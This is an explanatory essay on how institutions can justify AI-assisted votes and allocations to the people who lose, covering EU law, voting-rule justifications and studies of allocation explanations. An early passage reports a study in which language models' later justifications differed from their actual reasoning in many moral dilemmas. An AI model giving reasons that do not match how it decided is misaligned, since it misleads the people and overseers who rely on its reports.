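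The rule in the letter has to be the one the system applied, so the town can't simply ask a language model to decide and then write the reasons. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine leading models 200 moral dilemmas and had one of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the type of argument in each answer, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. Where they could compare a model's reasoning with the justification it gave afterwards, the type of argument differed in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A justification that differs from the reasoning isn't necessarily false, and for two of the models the researchers saw only a summary of the reasoning. Still, the town would do better to take its reasons from the system's specification and records.

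To report how it weighed a claim, the town has to know what gives a claim its weight. *How to be absolutely fair*, by Wintein and Heilmann, builds on a theory of fairness in which competing claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. The town measured strength by the number of users alone. The sentence admitting that nobody counted how much each person would benefit is probably the most useful in the letter, because it gives the lunch club its best argument for September, though an official might want to leave it out.

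The losers also need to know who would have lost under the alternative, and how much, before they can judge whose complaint is stronger. Krishna Menon's remark about the liver scheme, that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another, is true of every possible formula and so cannot justify the present one.

Recourse and explanation depend on each other. As Vredenburgh points out, a person needs an explanation to tell whether she has grounds for an appeal, and she needs an appeals process to use that explanation to overturn a refusal. Evidence that job seekers value an appeal whatever the error rate is another reason to offer one, but the town would owe the lunch club a way to correct its figures even if nobody used it.

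Lazar would want more than this letter contains. Citizens should be able to learn what data the developers trained the system on, whether a small change in the inputs would have reversed the result, and whether an equally accurate model would have chosen differently. Those details belong in a public file. Official reasons can grow without limit, as Caputo shows with a recent change to one number in the US standard for fine-particle pollution, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Abiri suggests a more manageable approach, in which institutions would publish stable principles for the system as a whole, send short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to ask for a review.

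### Losers who share no premise with the town

Suppose the lunch club's treasurer believes that a community must look after its old people before it spends anything on leisure. She will reject users per euro and any other rule based on the number of people served, so it won't matter to her that the floodlights serve more people. Could the town still owe her anything?

Training the AI system better would not help. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises work by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three ways of giving a model its values: crowdsourcing them, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and training on a written constitution. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods provides enough reason to believe a controversial answer or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

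Defenders of public reason usually reply that a justification need only satisfy reasonable people. This reply works against a fanatic, but the treasurer is not one, and a town that may decide which of its critics are reasonable will be tempted to leave out the awkward ones. On the stricter theory in Meinard and Tsoukiàs's *What is legitimate decision support?* (2022), an analyst who advises on a decision needs a justification that convinces the people it addresses, and has to seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. If the treasurer is one of those people, having to convince her gives her a veto over every grant. A council that must spend the money by December can't accept that, but it can ask for her strongest objection and publish it with a reply.

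She can also check some facts without sharing the council's values: whether the councillors approved the system, whether it applied the rule they approved, and where she can object. But she may dispute how the council weighed the claims and what it counted as a drawback of the alternative. On those questions, the town owes her an honest statement of what it valued and what it gave up, though it cannot owe her agreement. She has a right to that statement even if, as Skitka's research on moral conviction suggests, she won't accept the decision.

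This reliance on procedure has a limit. Meinard and Tsoukiàs imagine a majority that votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. Someone who judges legitimacy by procedure alone might call the decision legitimate, and the letter to the minority could be accurate under all five headings. But the letter would still not justify the decision to people who had lost their basic rights. Relying on procedure is reasonable when the town has passed over a kitchen, but much less so when no majority should be able to impose the loss.

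### When the parties are free to refuse

Now suppose both clubs want the town hall on Thursdays and ask an AI mediator to propose a timetable, which either may reject. It would be odd to demand a council vote on the mediator's principles. Vredenburgh limits the right she defends to institutions that people cannot avoid. Lazar's standards become very permissive when little is at stake. His example is unrequited love, in which one person has power over another but owes no account of how she uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt think the source of legitimacy varies with the kind of power, so consent may be enough for some systems while others need democratic authorisation.

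A voluntary mediator owes less than a state, but consent brings its own requirements. The clubs cannot meaningfully consent to a timetable if the draft hides what each has given up, so the mediator should tell them how it treated their main points. They also need a real alternative. If the council has indicated that whichever club refuses will lose its grant, the mediator is exercising some of the council's power and should meet standards closer to the council's. Lazar likewise doubts that people truly consent to large digital platforms, because they would have to give up too much to opt out of digital life.

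He also notes that people cannot consent on behalf of others. A choir that has always rehearsed in the hall on Thursdays but was not invited to the mediation has not agreed to anything. The clubs may owe each other only candour, but someone owes the choir a justification before it loses the hall.

### What European law requires

The EU already gives some losing parties a right to an explanation, though a narrower one than most of these philosophers defend. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone from personal data and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or the law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can state her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15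 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers argued for years about how much information that meant. The EU's Court of Justice gave an answer in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, much as the counterfactual letters in the German experiment did. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

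Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring, education or credit, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that Article 86 covers. Anyone relying on the article should check which dates are now in force.

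| What the loser should learn | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the system | Not required | Not required, beyond the system's role |
| What rule it applied | Yes, since the 2025 ruling | In part, through the main elements of the decision |
| How it weighed the claim | In part, as far as personal data affected the result | In part, through the main elements of the decision |
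| Who would have borne the cost of the alternative | Not required | Not required |
| What recourse remains | Human intervention and a chance to contest, in many cases | No appeal of its own |

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would help the lunch club much. The GDPR protects information about living people, and an association's application for a kitchen contains little of it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on whether individuals qualify for essential public benefits, but probably not grants to clubs. Ordinary administrative law may help the club more, because in many countries a public body has to give applicants reasons for its decisions.

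Both European rights belong to individuals. *Individual safeguards in the era of AI* observes that in the thinking behind the AI Act, "safeguard" became almost a synonym for "right", an entitlement that a particular person holds. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine what a right to explanation could do for litigants when judges use AI, and compare utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of that right. A litigant is well placed to use it because the judgment concerns her own case.

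A person who loses a vote is not owed an individual explanation. Suppose the town had polled its residents online about the two projects, with an AI system combining their preferences, and the floodlights had won. The system would have made no decision about any particular pensioner, so none of them could demand an explanation under Article 86, and Article 15 would at most let each ask about her own data. The duty to the political community that Lazar describes would cover them, but they could enforce it only by questioning their councillors, filing a freedom-of-information request or waiting for the next election.

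## Explaining a vote to those whose option lost

A vote has a single result, so the same explanation can serve everyone whose option lost. Computer scientists have developed several ways to generate such explanations automatically, and a small example is enough to compare them. Suppose nine voters rank three options and an AI system combines the rankings.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
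| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The system chooses B. The four voters who put A first ask why, since A had more first-place votes than either other option and would have won an ordinary British or American election.

The system could publish the nine rankings and the voting rule, so anyone could check the result. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, object that full vote counts contain more than people need and give them no new insight into the outcome. A's supporters can probably check the count themselves, but they want to know which facts about the votes made B the winner, and why those facts should matter more than first places. The next table lists the main possible explanations. An option gets two Borda points for each first place and one for each second place.

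| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| First or second places | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Last places | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda points | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Most votes against it in a head-to-head contest | 5 | 4 | 7 |

### Deriving the winner from principles

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, start from principles that the losers might accept and show that the result follows from them. Voting theorists call such principles axioms. The Condorcet principle, for example, requires that an option which beats every other option in a head-to-head majority contest be the only winner. A's supporters would get a very short explanation:

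> An option that a majority prefers to each of the others should win. Five of you preferred B to A, and seven preferred B to C.

Boixel and Endriss set four conditions for a justification. The audience must find the principles acceptable, and each step must apply one of them to particular ballots. Together the steps must force the result, and every step must be necessary. Finally, at least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles, because any result follows from principles that contradict each other. Even principles that sound harmless can contradict each other. For example, the Condorcet principle conflicts with reinforcement, which requires that an option that wins in each of two groups of voters also wins when the groups vote together.

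To justify B, their program lists how the principles apply to particular ballots, adds the assumption that B is not the winner, and looks for a minimal set of statements that contradict each other. The explanation is that set without the added assumption. The search can be slow because some principles compare the actual ballots with others that the same people might have cast. With three options, each person can rank them in six ways or not vote, so *n* people can produce 7ⁿ − 1 sets of ballots, which is 342 for three people and over 40 million for nine. The original program took between 5 and 30 minutes to find every justification of one result for three voters. B needs no such search because its win follows from the Condorcet principle in one step.

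A's supporters may not accept the Condorcet principle, which does not take into account how many people love an option. Boixel and Endriss concede that it encodes a rather complex argument and may be closer to a family of voting rules than to a basic principle. But B also wins under the Borda rule, which elects the option with the most Borda points. The economist Peyton Young proved that only this rule satisfies reinforcement and three other principles: it treats all the options alike, elects a lone voter's favourite, and declares a tie among all the options if every head-to-head contest is tied. The institution could therefore publish both justifications and hope that each voter likes one of them.

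But few voters would follow the proof of Young's theorem. In the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss (2024) writes that we can hardly expect an audience to understand such results, and admits that researchers don't yet know what makes an explanation convincing.

### Listing the winner's strengths

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, take a simpler approach. They collected six features that voting theorists consider desirable in a winner, which are the six measures in the table above. (Their version of "first or second places" is the Bucklin score, which adds second places only if no option has a majority of first places.) An algorithm then chooses which of them to mention:

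1. Drop every feature on which another option does better than the winner.
2. For each remaining feature, add up the winner's lead over each of the other options.
3. Divide the total by the highest value the feature can take, so that different scales become comparable.
4. Report the three features with the highest scores.

For B, the algorithm drops the feature that counts first places, because A leads on it by 4 to 3. If the head-to-head feature counts contests won, the remaining features score as follows.

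| Feature | Lead over A | Lead over C | Highest value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contests won | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| First or second places | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Last places | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Borda points | 4 | 5 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Most votes against it | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.44 |

A's supporters would therefore read that B beat both of the other options head to head, that all nine voters ranked B first or second, and that nobody ranked B last. This explanation is easier to follow than a proof, but its last two reasons are the same fact, because with three options, ranking B first or second is the same as not ranking it last.

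The list also leaves out the only fact in A's favour, that A had the most first places. A's supporters know this, since it is why they are asking, and they may well take the omission for evasion. The list doesn't show how the system reached its decision either. The algorithm needs only the votes and the name of the winner, so it would produce the same three reasons whether the system had used the Borda rule, a run-off or its owner's private opinion.

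### The fewest comparisons that rule A out

Both of these methods produce arguments for B, but A's supporters may be more interested in why A lost. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) look for the smallest set of comparisons that guarantees an option's defeat, whatever the results of the remaining comparisons.

Suppose the system used the Copeland rule, which chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Three options make three contests, and either of these pairs of results is enough to rule A out:

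- **B beats A and C beats A.** A has won nothing, while either B or C must have won the contest between them.
- **B beats A and B beats C.** B has won twice, and A can have won at most once.

Contet and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation, but "B beats A and B beats C" and "B beats A and C beats A" are equally short. In their 2025 paper on why winners win, they recommend breaking such ties in favour of the explanation that contains more of the winner's victories. That would favour the first, which also explains B's success. The second seems a better explanation of why A lost, though, because A's supporters learn from it that a majority preferred each alternative to A. Experiments would be needed to find out which one people prefer, and Contet and colleagues had not yet tested their explanations on users.

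The explanation gets longer under other rules. Under the Borda rule, an option earns a point each time a voter prefers it to another option. A takes part in 18 comparisons, two for each voter. It loses ten of these, so it can have at most eight points. The three options share 27 points, an average of nine, so at least one of the others must have more than A. This proves that A lost, but doesn't identify the winner. The proof needs all ten defeats, because if A had lost only nine comparisons, it could have reached the average and shared first place.

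Even the two-part explanation for the Copeland rule rests on a count, since "B beats A" sums up nine rankings. That count was very close. If one of the five voters who ranked A last had ranked it first, keeping the other options in the same order, A would have won both of its contests by 5 to 4. Neither version of the explanation shows this, though A's supporters would surely want to know. The closeness matters even more if an AI system has estimated the rankings, as the language model does in the tool that Fulay and colleagues built. If the system is mistaken about one voter, B could be the wrong winner even though the proof that A lost looks flawless.

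Other votes select several options at once, such as a committee or the projects in a town budget. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) explains why an option lost such a vote partly by showing which winning options its supporters helped to choose.

### Testing reasons on people who lost

Suryanarayana and colleagues tested their feature-based reasons on 465 American crowd-workers. Each took the part of one of 29 voters choosing between three cereal brands from a distant country. The participants had no preferences of their own among these brands, so the researchers assigned each person a ranking and paid a bonus that depended on the result. The bonus was smallest if the person's third choice won, twice as large for their second and four times as large for their first, but no participant's first choice won.

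None of the participants learned the voting rule. About a third saw only the votes and the winner. Another third also read up to three reasons selected by the algorithm. The rest read reasons that other crowd-workers had written and another group had picked as the most convincing.

The algorithm's reasons and those written by people both raised average satisfaction and acceptance. The gains were 13% to 22% of the distance from the score without reasons to the top of the five-point scale, so a score of 3 would have risen by about 0.26 to 0.44 points. The gain was larger among participants whose last choice had won than among those whose second choice had won. The algorithm's reasons also reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won, but the reasons written by people had no clear effect on this.

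The researchers measured "acceptance" in an unusual sense, asking whether the brand had been "rightfully elected" and so whether participants agreed with the result rather than whether they would abide by it. They also excluded anyone who said they were satisfied about missing the full bonus. Because they asked about this after giving the reasons, they may have excluded some people whom the reasons had reconciled to losing. The three groups were almost equal in size (158, 154 and 153), which suggests that the exclusions didn't distort the comparison much.

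Reasons helped least when the winner's only advantage was having the most first places. They did not increase satisfaction and increased acceptance only slightly. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that people already know the rule that the option with the most first places wins, so there is less to explain. This is probably only part of the answer, because reasons did help when the winner led on both first places and the other five features. Participants could see the full table of votes and may have noticed when a winner had only one advantage. Each comparison had only about 26 people per group, so the differences between cases are rough estimates.

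The results suggest opposite predictions about how much difference reasons would make to A's supporters. B won without the most first-place votes, and reasons made the largest difference in such cases. But B was also the second choice of A's supporters, and reasons made less difference to people who got their second choice.

### A study in which explanations made no difference

In *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, Barile, Najafian and colleagues report a preregistered study of 400 people that found no benefit from explanations. Participants read how four friends had each rated three restaurants from one to five stars, and saw which restaurant a system recommended. The researchers varied the rule the system used. For example, one rule chose the restaurant with the highest total, and another chose the one whose lowest rating was highest. Some participants received no explanation, some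 a basic description of the rule, and others a more detailed account of how it had led to this restaurant.

Participants rated whether the recommendation was fair, whether the friends would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied. The rule used to choose the restaurant accounted for roughly 27% to 34% of the variation in these ratings, and the explanation accounted for practically none. Participants gave the lowest ratings to a rule that chose whichever restaurant had the highest single score. It recommended a restaurant that one friend had given five stars and the other three had given one star, and explaining the rule did not make the recommendation seem fairer.

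Barile and colleagues tried to confirm an earlier study in which explanations of some rules had seemed to improve people's views. Participants in that study each saw several rules and rated the explanations instead of the recommendations. Barile and colleagues suspect that the participants were partly rating the rules themselves.

Several differences could explain why the cereal experiment had a different result. The participants in the restaurant study were outsiders who had lost nothing, and they could take in all twelve ratings at a glance. They also read explanations of the rule, whereas the cereal voters read about the winner's merits. Describing a bad rule may just make it clearer to people what to object to. Barile and colleagues also recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

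The cereal experiment is the better guide to how A's supporters would react, because they have lost something. But it is a single experiment with small bonuses, and the restaurant study gives good reason to doubt that just describing the rule would achieve much.

### The same votes, another winner

Suryanarayana and colleagues used two of their sets of votes twice, with a different winner each time. Some participants therefore read the algorithm's explanation of why one brand deserved to win, and others read its explanation of why another brand did. Both explanations were based on the same 29 rankings, and every reason in them was true.

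The nine rankings allow the same thing. If the system had counted only first places, A would have won, and the algorithm would have told the five losing voters, quite correctly, that A had the most first places. A justification from principles takes more work. The seven principles in Boixel and Endriss's study cannot justify A. The Borda rule satisfies six of them and chooses B, so those six do not force a victory for A, and the seventh is the Condorcet principle, which requires B. But suppose someone adds the principle that only first choices count. A now follows in four steps:

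1. Set aside two ballots for each option. They balance exactly, so these six voters produce a three-way tie.
2. Of the three ballots left, take one for A and one for B. These two voters produce a tie between A and B.
3. The last ballot is for A, so A wins in this group of one.
4. A is the only option that wins or ties in all three groups. By reinforcement, A wins when everybody votes together.

The proof is valid, and its new principle underlies ordinary elections in many countries. The institution would send the proof to five people who had all ranked A last.

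True reasons cannot justify every result. C leads on none of the six features, and none of the principles mentioned so far would make it the winner. Boixel and Endriss also checked all 216 ways three voters can rank three options. In 204 of them, one option beats both others, and the seven principles never justified any other result.

Larger groups leave more room for disagreement. Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, imagine five sommeliers who rank Amarone, Brunello and Chianti. Chianti beats each of the other wines head to head, so by the Condorcet principle it should win alone. But the sommeliers can also be split into two groups. Two of them put Amarone last and disagree about the other wines, so Brunello and Chianti tie. The rankings of the other three are symmetrical, so all three wines tie. Brunello and Chianti are winners in both groups,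 so by reinforcement they should share the overall victory. Besides reinforcement, this argument assumes only that a wine should not win if everyone prefers the same other wine to it, and that the rule should treat all wines alike.

Boixel and Endriss proved that a single set of principles can never justify two different results from the same votes. Different sets can justify different results, so an explanation of this kind often moves the dispute from the winner to the principles. That can be useful before a decision. Boixel and Endriss imagine colleagues who take a straw poll, look at which principles would support each proposal, and then continue their discussion. It is more worrying after a decision. Users of the online tool that Boixel and colleagues built enter the rankings, pick the result they want to justify, and tick the principles they are willing to use. An official who had already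 decided on a winner could likewise choose principles to justify it.

In their survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) observe that losers can easily challenge a result because no voting rule meets every reasonable demand. They conclude that an explanation also has to show what is wrong with the alternative. The algorithm's list of B's merits does not address the strongest argument of A's supporters, which is that A had the most first places. A good answer is that A had this lead only because the five voters who liked it least were divided between B and C. Without C on the ballot, B would have had five first places to A's four.

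### Fixing the rule before the vote

An institution can remove much of the suspicion by choosing the rule before the vote. If it announced the Copeland rule in March and held the vote in April, it could not have picked the rule because it liked B. A's supporters could then settle whether the system had followed the rule by checking "B beats A and C beats A" against the ballots.

The institution could also settle on principles first and derive the voting rule from them. Boixel and Endriss describe a research centre whose members cannot agree on a voting rule, so they rank principles by their appeal. For each decision, the members choose the result that the best set of principles can justify. Endriss gives an example that ranks the Condorcet principle first and the four principles behind the Borda rule second. This ordering gives Black's rule, which elects the option that beats each of the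 others or, if no option does, the Borda winner. Under Black's rule, the nine voters would get B.

An organiser who chooses the voting rule early can still choose it to favour one option. For example, an organiser who knew from a poll that A's opponents were divided could help A by announcing well before the vote that only first places would count. An AI system that predicts people's preferences would make this manipulation easier, since the organiser could test every rule on the predicted votes before announcing one.

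Choosing the rule early also doesn't mean that the losers agreed to it. In another of Boixel and Endriss's examples, a professional society's statutes prescribe a voting rule that most delegates had no part in adopting, and that some distrust because they do not fully understand it. The election committee publishes the anonymised ballots with a justification of the result. Boixel and Endriss would let the committee use principles other than those that define the rule, if those principles happen to support the result and are more convincing. That brings back part of the problem, because the committee is again choosing its reasons after seeing the votes. Lazar would call such an explanation a mere justification, since it could persuade the delegates without telling them how the society actually decides. To avoid this, the committee would have to publish the rule and its reasons for the rule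 before the vote.

Even then, A's supporters may think that the institution chose the wrong rule. Choosing the rule in advance gives them evidence that nobody rigged the result against them, the kind of fact that made losers less greedy in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues, but it doesn't show them that head-to-head contests matter more than first places. The institution can give its reasons for believing that they do. It should also tell A's supporters that A would have won if only first places had counted, which none of the three methods would include. They could then argue for that rule before the next vote.

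## Explaining an allocation to those who got less

An allocation, unlike a vote, gives each party its own result. When an AI allocator divides nursery places or storage space, each person who misses out asks about the particular thing she didn't get, such as the afternoon place or room for a bed. The answer depends on what other people asked for, which she usually can't see. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that she may not even know the system's goal, because it depends on everybody's preferences.

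An institution can show someone who got less what would have happened if she had got what she wanted. It can also cite a guarantee that the whole allocation meets, or a cutoff that she fell short of.

### Solving the problem again

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, describe a program that produces contrastive explanations for allocations of many kinds. It works in four steps:

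1. The system finds the allocation with the highest total benefit.
2. A party names a result that it wanted and did not get.
3. The program adds that result as a constraint and solves the problem again.
4. It compares the two allocations and lists who would gain, who would lose, and how much.

The second allocation could differ from the first in dozens of ways, which would make the list very long. The program therefore also counts the changes, and two weights determine whether it prioritizes a high total or a short list.

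Suppose a nursery has one morning place and one afternoon place for three children. It scores how much each child would benefit from each place and chooses the allocation with the highest total score.

| Child | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 |

The best allocation gives Ben the morning place and Ana the afternoon place, for a total of 13 points. Cara gets nothing, and her mother asks why she didn't get the afternoon place. If the program had to give Cara that place, the best allocation would move Ana to the morning, for a total of 12. Cara would gain 4 points and Ana 2, but Ben would lose his morning place and 7 points.

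That answer puts the total first. If the program puts a short list first, it leaves Ben where he is and replaces Ana with Cara. The total is then 11, and Ana is the one who loses. Both answers are true, but they give Cara's mother a different idea of who would lose if her daughter gained. When Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings, the results matched in total and in length for 67 of 100 storage problems, but only 9 of 100 delivery-routing problems.

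A contrastive explanation can also expose a mistake. Suppose Ben's family moved away last week and nobody told the nursery. If the nursery tells Cara's mother that her request would take away Ben's place, she may know that he has gone. She would have nothing to check if the nursery told her only that the total would fall by 1. With Ben gone, granting her request would leave nobody worse off, since Ana would move to a place that suits her better and Cara would take the afternoon.

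Sometimes the program can find the mistake itself. Suppose it had stopped too early, with Ben in the morning and the afternoon place empty. Adding Cara would raise the total from 7 to 11 without taking anything from anyone. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, call a contrastive explanation valid only if the alternative is no better than the original. They prove that a valid explanation always exists if the question concerns at most *k* assignments and no change to *k* or fewer assignments would improve the solution. A poor solution may have no valid explanation, and the institution should then correct the allocation instead of defending it. Cara might still miss out after the correction, because Ana would benefit more from the empty place.

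### Satisfaction and the wish to complain

Zehtabi and colleagues tested their explanations on 207 computer science students, who imagined getting a bad result in two or three of four tasks. In the storage task, each student played Tal, one of seven people sharing 55 units of space. Tal wanted to store a bed, which takes up 25 units, but got room only for a computer and a fan.

Some students read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". Others read that total utility would decrease if the bed went in. The rest read that it would decrease by 13, and saw a table of what Tal and four other people would have to take out. The next table compares, on five-point scales, students who read the apology with those who read the full explanation.

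| Task | Satisfaction: apology | Satisfaction: full | Wish to complain: apology | Wish to complain: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.58 | 2.77 | 4.11 | 2.97 |
| Dividing up work | 1.63 | 2.59 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.40 | 2.54 | 4.15 | 3.42 |
| Delivery routes | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.64 | 2.85 |

The evidence is weakest for the task of dividing up work, where the overall differences between the explanations were not quite statistically significant. In that task, the one-line statement about total utility did about as well as the full table, although it gave students nothing to check.

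A second experiment, with 40 computer science students and graduates, had less clear-cut results. It compared contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe what a person could have entered differently to get the result she wanted.

| Rating | Before | After contrastive | After counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage: satisfaction | 1.37 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Storage: wish to complain | 4.42 | 3.05 | 3.81 |
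| Wedding: satisfaction | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| Wedding: wish to complain | 3.27 | 2.59 | 2.60 |

Across both kinds of explanation, satisfaction rose by 1.06 points in the storage task and fell by 0.18 in the wedding task, though the fall could easily be chance. The wish to complain fell in both tasks, by 0.97 for storage and 0.67 for the wedding. The contrastive explanation reduced it more than the counterfactual one did, but only in the storage task. Zehtabi and colleagues also conclude that contrastive explanations raised satisfaction more, but their test of that difference was not significant.

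The wedding result probably has more to do with how bad the seating was than with the wedding setting. Participants in the second experiment started near the middle of the satisfaction scale, while those in the first started at 1.14 and did become more satisfied. The second experiment also had no group that read only an apology, so getting any reply at all may explain some of the drop in the wish to complain.

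The wish to complain is closer to decision acceptance than satisfaction is, but these students had nothing real to complain about. A drop in the wish to complain is also good only if the allocation was right. If Ben has moved away, for example, Cara's mother ought to complain.

Counterfactual explanations have a further drawback in allocation. Tal would have had to value the bed at 17 to get it in, but the scale ended at 5. And if the nursery relied on parents' own scores, telling Cara's mother that a 6 would have been enough would teach her to exaggerate.

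In the first experiment, students were generally more satisfied with the full explanation than with the one-line statement, whereas Rachmut and colleagues found that people preferred shorter explanations. These findings may be compatible, because the optimised version of Rachmut and colleagues' program leaves out only what the argument doesn't need. It starts with the largest cost and stops once those listed justify the original solution. Tal would need to be told only that Ziv would lose a fridge and a table worth 8, while Tal would gain 2.

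### Guarantees

Spliddit, a free website, helps housemates decide who gets which room and at what rent. Its main guarantee is that nobody will prefer another person's room at that room's rent. Economists call such a division envy-free:

value of own room − its rent ≥ value of any other room − that room's rent

In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal, Mash and colleagues give a real example from the site, with a total rent of $2,935. Each tenant's values for the rooms must add up to the total rent. Each tenant got the room with the same number as theirs.

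| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to tenant 1 | $2,227 | $708 | $0 |
| Value to tenant 2 | $258 | $1,378 | $1,299 |
| Value to tenant 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $935 |
| Rent (rounded) | $1,813 | $600 | $521 |

Tenant 3 got the room she liked least, but she values it at $414 more than its rent. She values room 2 at only $400 more than its rent, and room 1 at far less than its rent. She can check this from her own values and the three rents, without knowing what anyone else entered.

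She can't learn from the guarantee why her rent isn't lower, or even whether it could have been higher. With rents of $1,571, $722 and $643, she would pay $121 more for the same room, and there would still be no envy. In 2015 Spliddit began choosing the envy-free rents that leave the worst-off tenant as well off as possible. Gal and colleagues asked 46 users to compare these rents with arbitrary envy-free ones for their own homes. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with their own share averaged 4.27 under the new method and 3.19 under the arbitrary rents, and ratings of fairness to the others averaged 4.15 and 2.82. Both sets of rents met the same guarantee, so the guarantee alone evidently didn't explain how satisfied people were.

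It can also be fragile. *Robust Rental Harmony* criticises Spliddit and similar tools for choosing prices "on the boundary of envy". Tenant 2, for example, values rooms 2 and 3 at about $778 more than their respective rents, so she would envy tenant 3 if she came to like room 3 slightly more. Without payments to even things out, there may be no envy-free division at all. The computing magazine XRDS gives the example of two people who want the same diamond, one of whom will go without.

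In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) watched 71 people use Spliddit in groups to divide snacks and drinks they could keep. After seeing the result, each group read how the algorithm worked and what it guaranteed, and saw a table of everyone's valuations and shares. In interviews, participants said the description alone did not make them see the result as fair. The table reassured some, who found the shares were worth about the same, and upset others, who found somebody had got much less.

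Finally, participants could try out other divisions on the screen and discuss them. Afterward, every group thought the result was fair, although only 22% of the groups had changed it. One participant said that trying to change it had made her "even more solid about admitting the result". Participants were in effect asking contrastive questions and working out the answers themselves. It is unclear how much trying out other divisions contributed, because the discussion took place at the same stage and there was no comparison group.

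### Cutoffs

Many school systems use deferred acceptance, in which students first apply to the top school on their lists. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and the others apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. According to *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025), one cutoff per programme, the score needed to get in, summarises the outcome. A student who knows the cutoffs can check that she got the school she ranked highest among those whose cutoffs she met.

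She can't check whether the students above the cutoff deserved their scores. Some may have claimed a priority they weren't entitled to. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) analyses when checking such a claim could change a school's choice. A cutoff also doesn't justify the priorities themselves. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes that priorities in public systems reflect policy aims more than the schools' own preferences, so a student who objects to them needs an answer from the education authority.

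Chinese cities take this kind of checking so seriously that it has affected how they allocate school places. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*, study cities where sought-after high schools reserve seats, often half or more, for students from particular middle schools. Suppose a high school has one open seat, one reserved for middle school X and one reserved for middle school Y. A student with 690 points takes the open seat, and a student from X with 680 takes X's seat. Nobody from Y applies, so Y's seat becomes open and goes to a student with 670. The student with 680 now has a reserved seat, while someone with a lower score has an open one. This allocation is correct, but students who see such a result often think someone made a mistake.

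Partly for this reason, some cities, including Shenzhen in 2022, switched to allocating open and reserved seats in two separate stages, each with its own cutoffs. The result is easy to check, but students have to gamble, because anyone who gets a place in the first stage can't try for a better one in the second. Hu and Zhang recommend a one-stage method that gives a reserved seat only to students who miss the school's open cutoff. Students could then check both their school and their type of seat without gambling.

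Cutoffs don't work when students need different amounts of something scarce. In a simplified version of an example from *Priority Blockers* (2026), a school has three units of specialist support. The two students with the highest priority need two units each, and the third needs one. The school can admit the first and third students but not the first and second. If the school told the second student that her priority was too low, she would rightly reject that explanation, since someone below her got in. The school could make a cutoff explanation true by stopping at the first student it can't fit in, but then the third student would lose her place at her favourite school and the second would gain nothing. A contrastive explanation would be better, because it could show the second student that admitting her would leave too little support for the first.

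| Explanation | What the loser can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with names | Whether the people named still want what they got | How much they would benefit, and whether the system has the right goal |
| Contrastive, total only | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Guarantee | Whether she would prefer another share | Whether another allocation with the same guarantee would suit her better |
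| Cutoff | Whether she got the best school she qualified for | Whether other students' priorities are genuine and the rules sensible |

### Other people's private claims

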